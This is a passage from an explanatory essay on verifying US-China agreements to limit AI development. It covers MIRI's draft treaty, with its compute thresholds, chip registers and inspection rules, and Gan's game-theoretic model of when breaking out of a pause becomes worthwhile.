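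None of the technical methods is ready for a treaty between rivals. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every problem they found, but they expected that countries could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying need less preparation. Later work has left important gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen once somebody detects a violation. Even a successful check proves only that a country followed a technical rule. If the rule limits the size of training runs but a small run can produce a dangerous model, every country could comply and still be in danger.

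### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

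The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what China's DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating.

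Governments would have to reveal far more than in any existing AI agreement. Within 120 days, each would hand over a register of its chip clusters, listing locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Before a monitored training run, the developer would have to disclose all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be present, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. Inspectors could interview researchers and work inside organisations that posed a high risk. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site.

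The technical body would pass everything it received to both the United States and China, so on paper Chinese officials could examine an American company's training code, and American officials a Chinese company's. But inspectors should see few methods that were new to them, because monitored runs would be well below the frontier and could use only approved methods. Inspectors also couldn't remove any data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues still accept that the agreement could leak sensitive information and would give up America's lead in AI. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, which would make the agreement easier to sign but also easier to evade.

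A more basic weakness is that surprise inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council. At first the United States and China would be its only members, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, as they do with nuclear inspections. This would help, but a state can refuse for innocent reasons, as Coe and Vaynman think Iraq did.

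The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about a ninth as much in two years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking a research ban, some aimed at finding secret projects, and informally ranks them by costs and benefits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

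Some people doubt that the United States needs China's agreement at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights could preserve the American lead. Washington could then regulate its own companies without fear of foreign competitors, and without foreign inspectors. But the lead would have to be long enough to use, and the British AI Security Institute's tests of AI models' hacking skill suggest that it may not be.

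### Breaking out of an agreement

The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A government could therefore expel the inspectors, switch its data centres to training and try to build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. If countries destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They are still optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Willingness to enforce matters most, because inspections cannot prevent a country from breaking the agreement openly.

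*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their AI, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly carried on from the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would learn less from the leader as the gap closed. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project that starts later catches up faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it complied for a year before cheating, and in 5.7 months if it complied for two.

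In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and a return to racing is worth 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%. As the follower needs less time to catch up, keeping the chance that high takes more intensive monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The cost reaches that limit once the follower can catch up in 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

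| Change to Gan's example | Month at which the agreement can no longer hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't hold even at the start |

A plan by the AI Futures Project imagines a pause of five years, far longer than any of these. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council could limit the number of new AI chips, a remedy that Gan's example lacks. If computing power stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking, so a cap on chip production might do more for a long agreement than better detectors would.

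The 32% is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, which in this example would cost more than cooperation is worth. Governments would presumably pay that much, but only if they feared extinction as much as Scher and colleagues do.

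Gan invented the payoffs, so the months are only illustrative. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would be much less tempting, because the leader in the example still finishes first when it restarts on schedule after a three-year pause. The only drawback of monitoring that Gan counts is the resources it uses. If inspections also taught each country how to attack the other, as Coe and Vaynman fear, both would accept less monitoring and the agreement would fail sooner.
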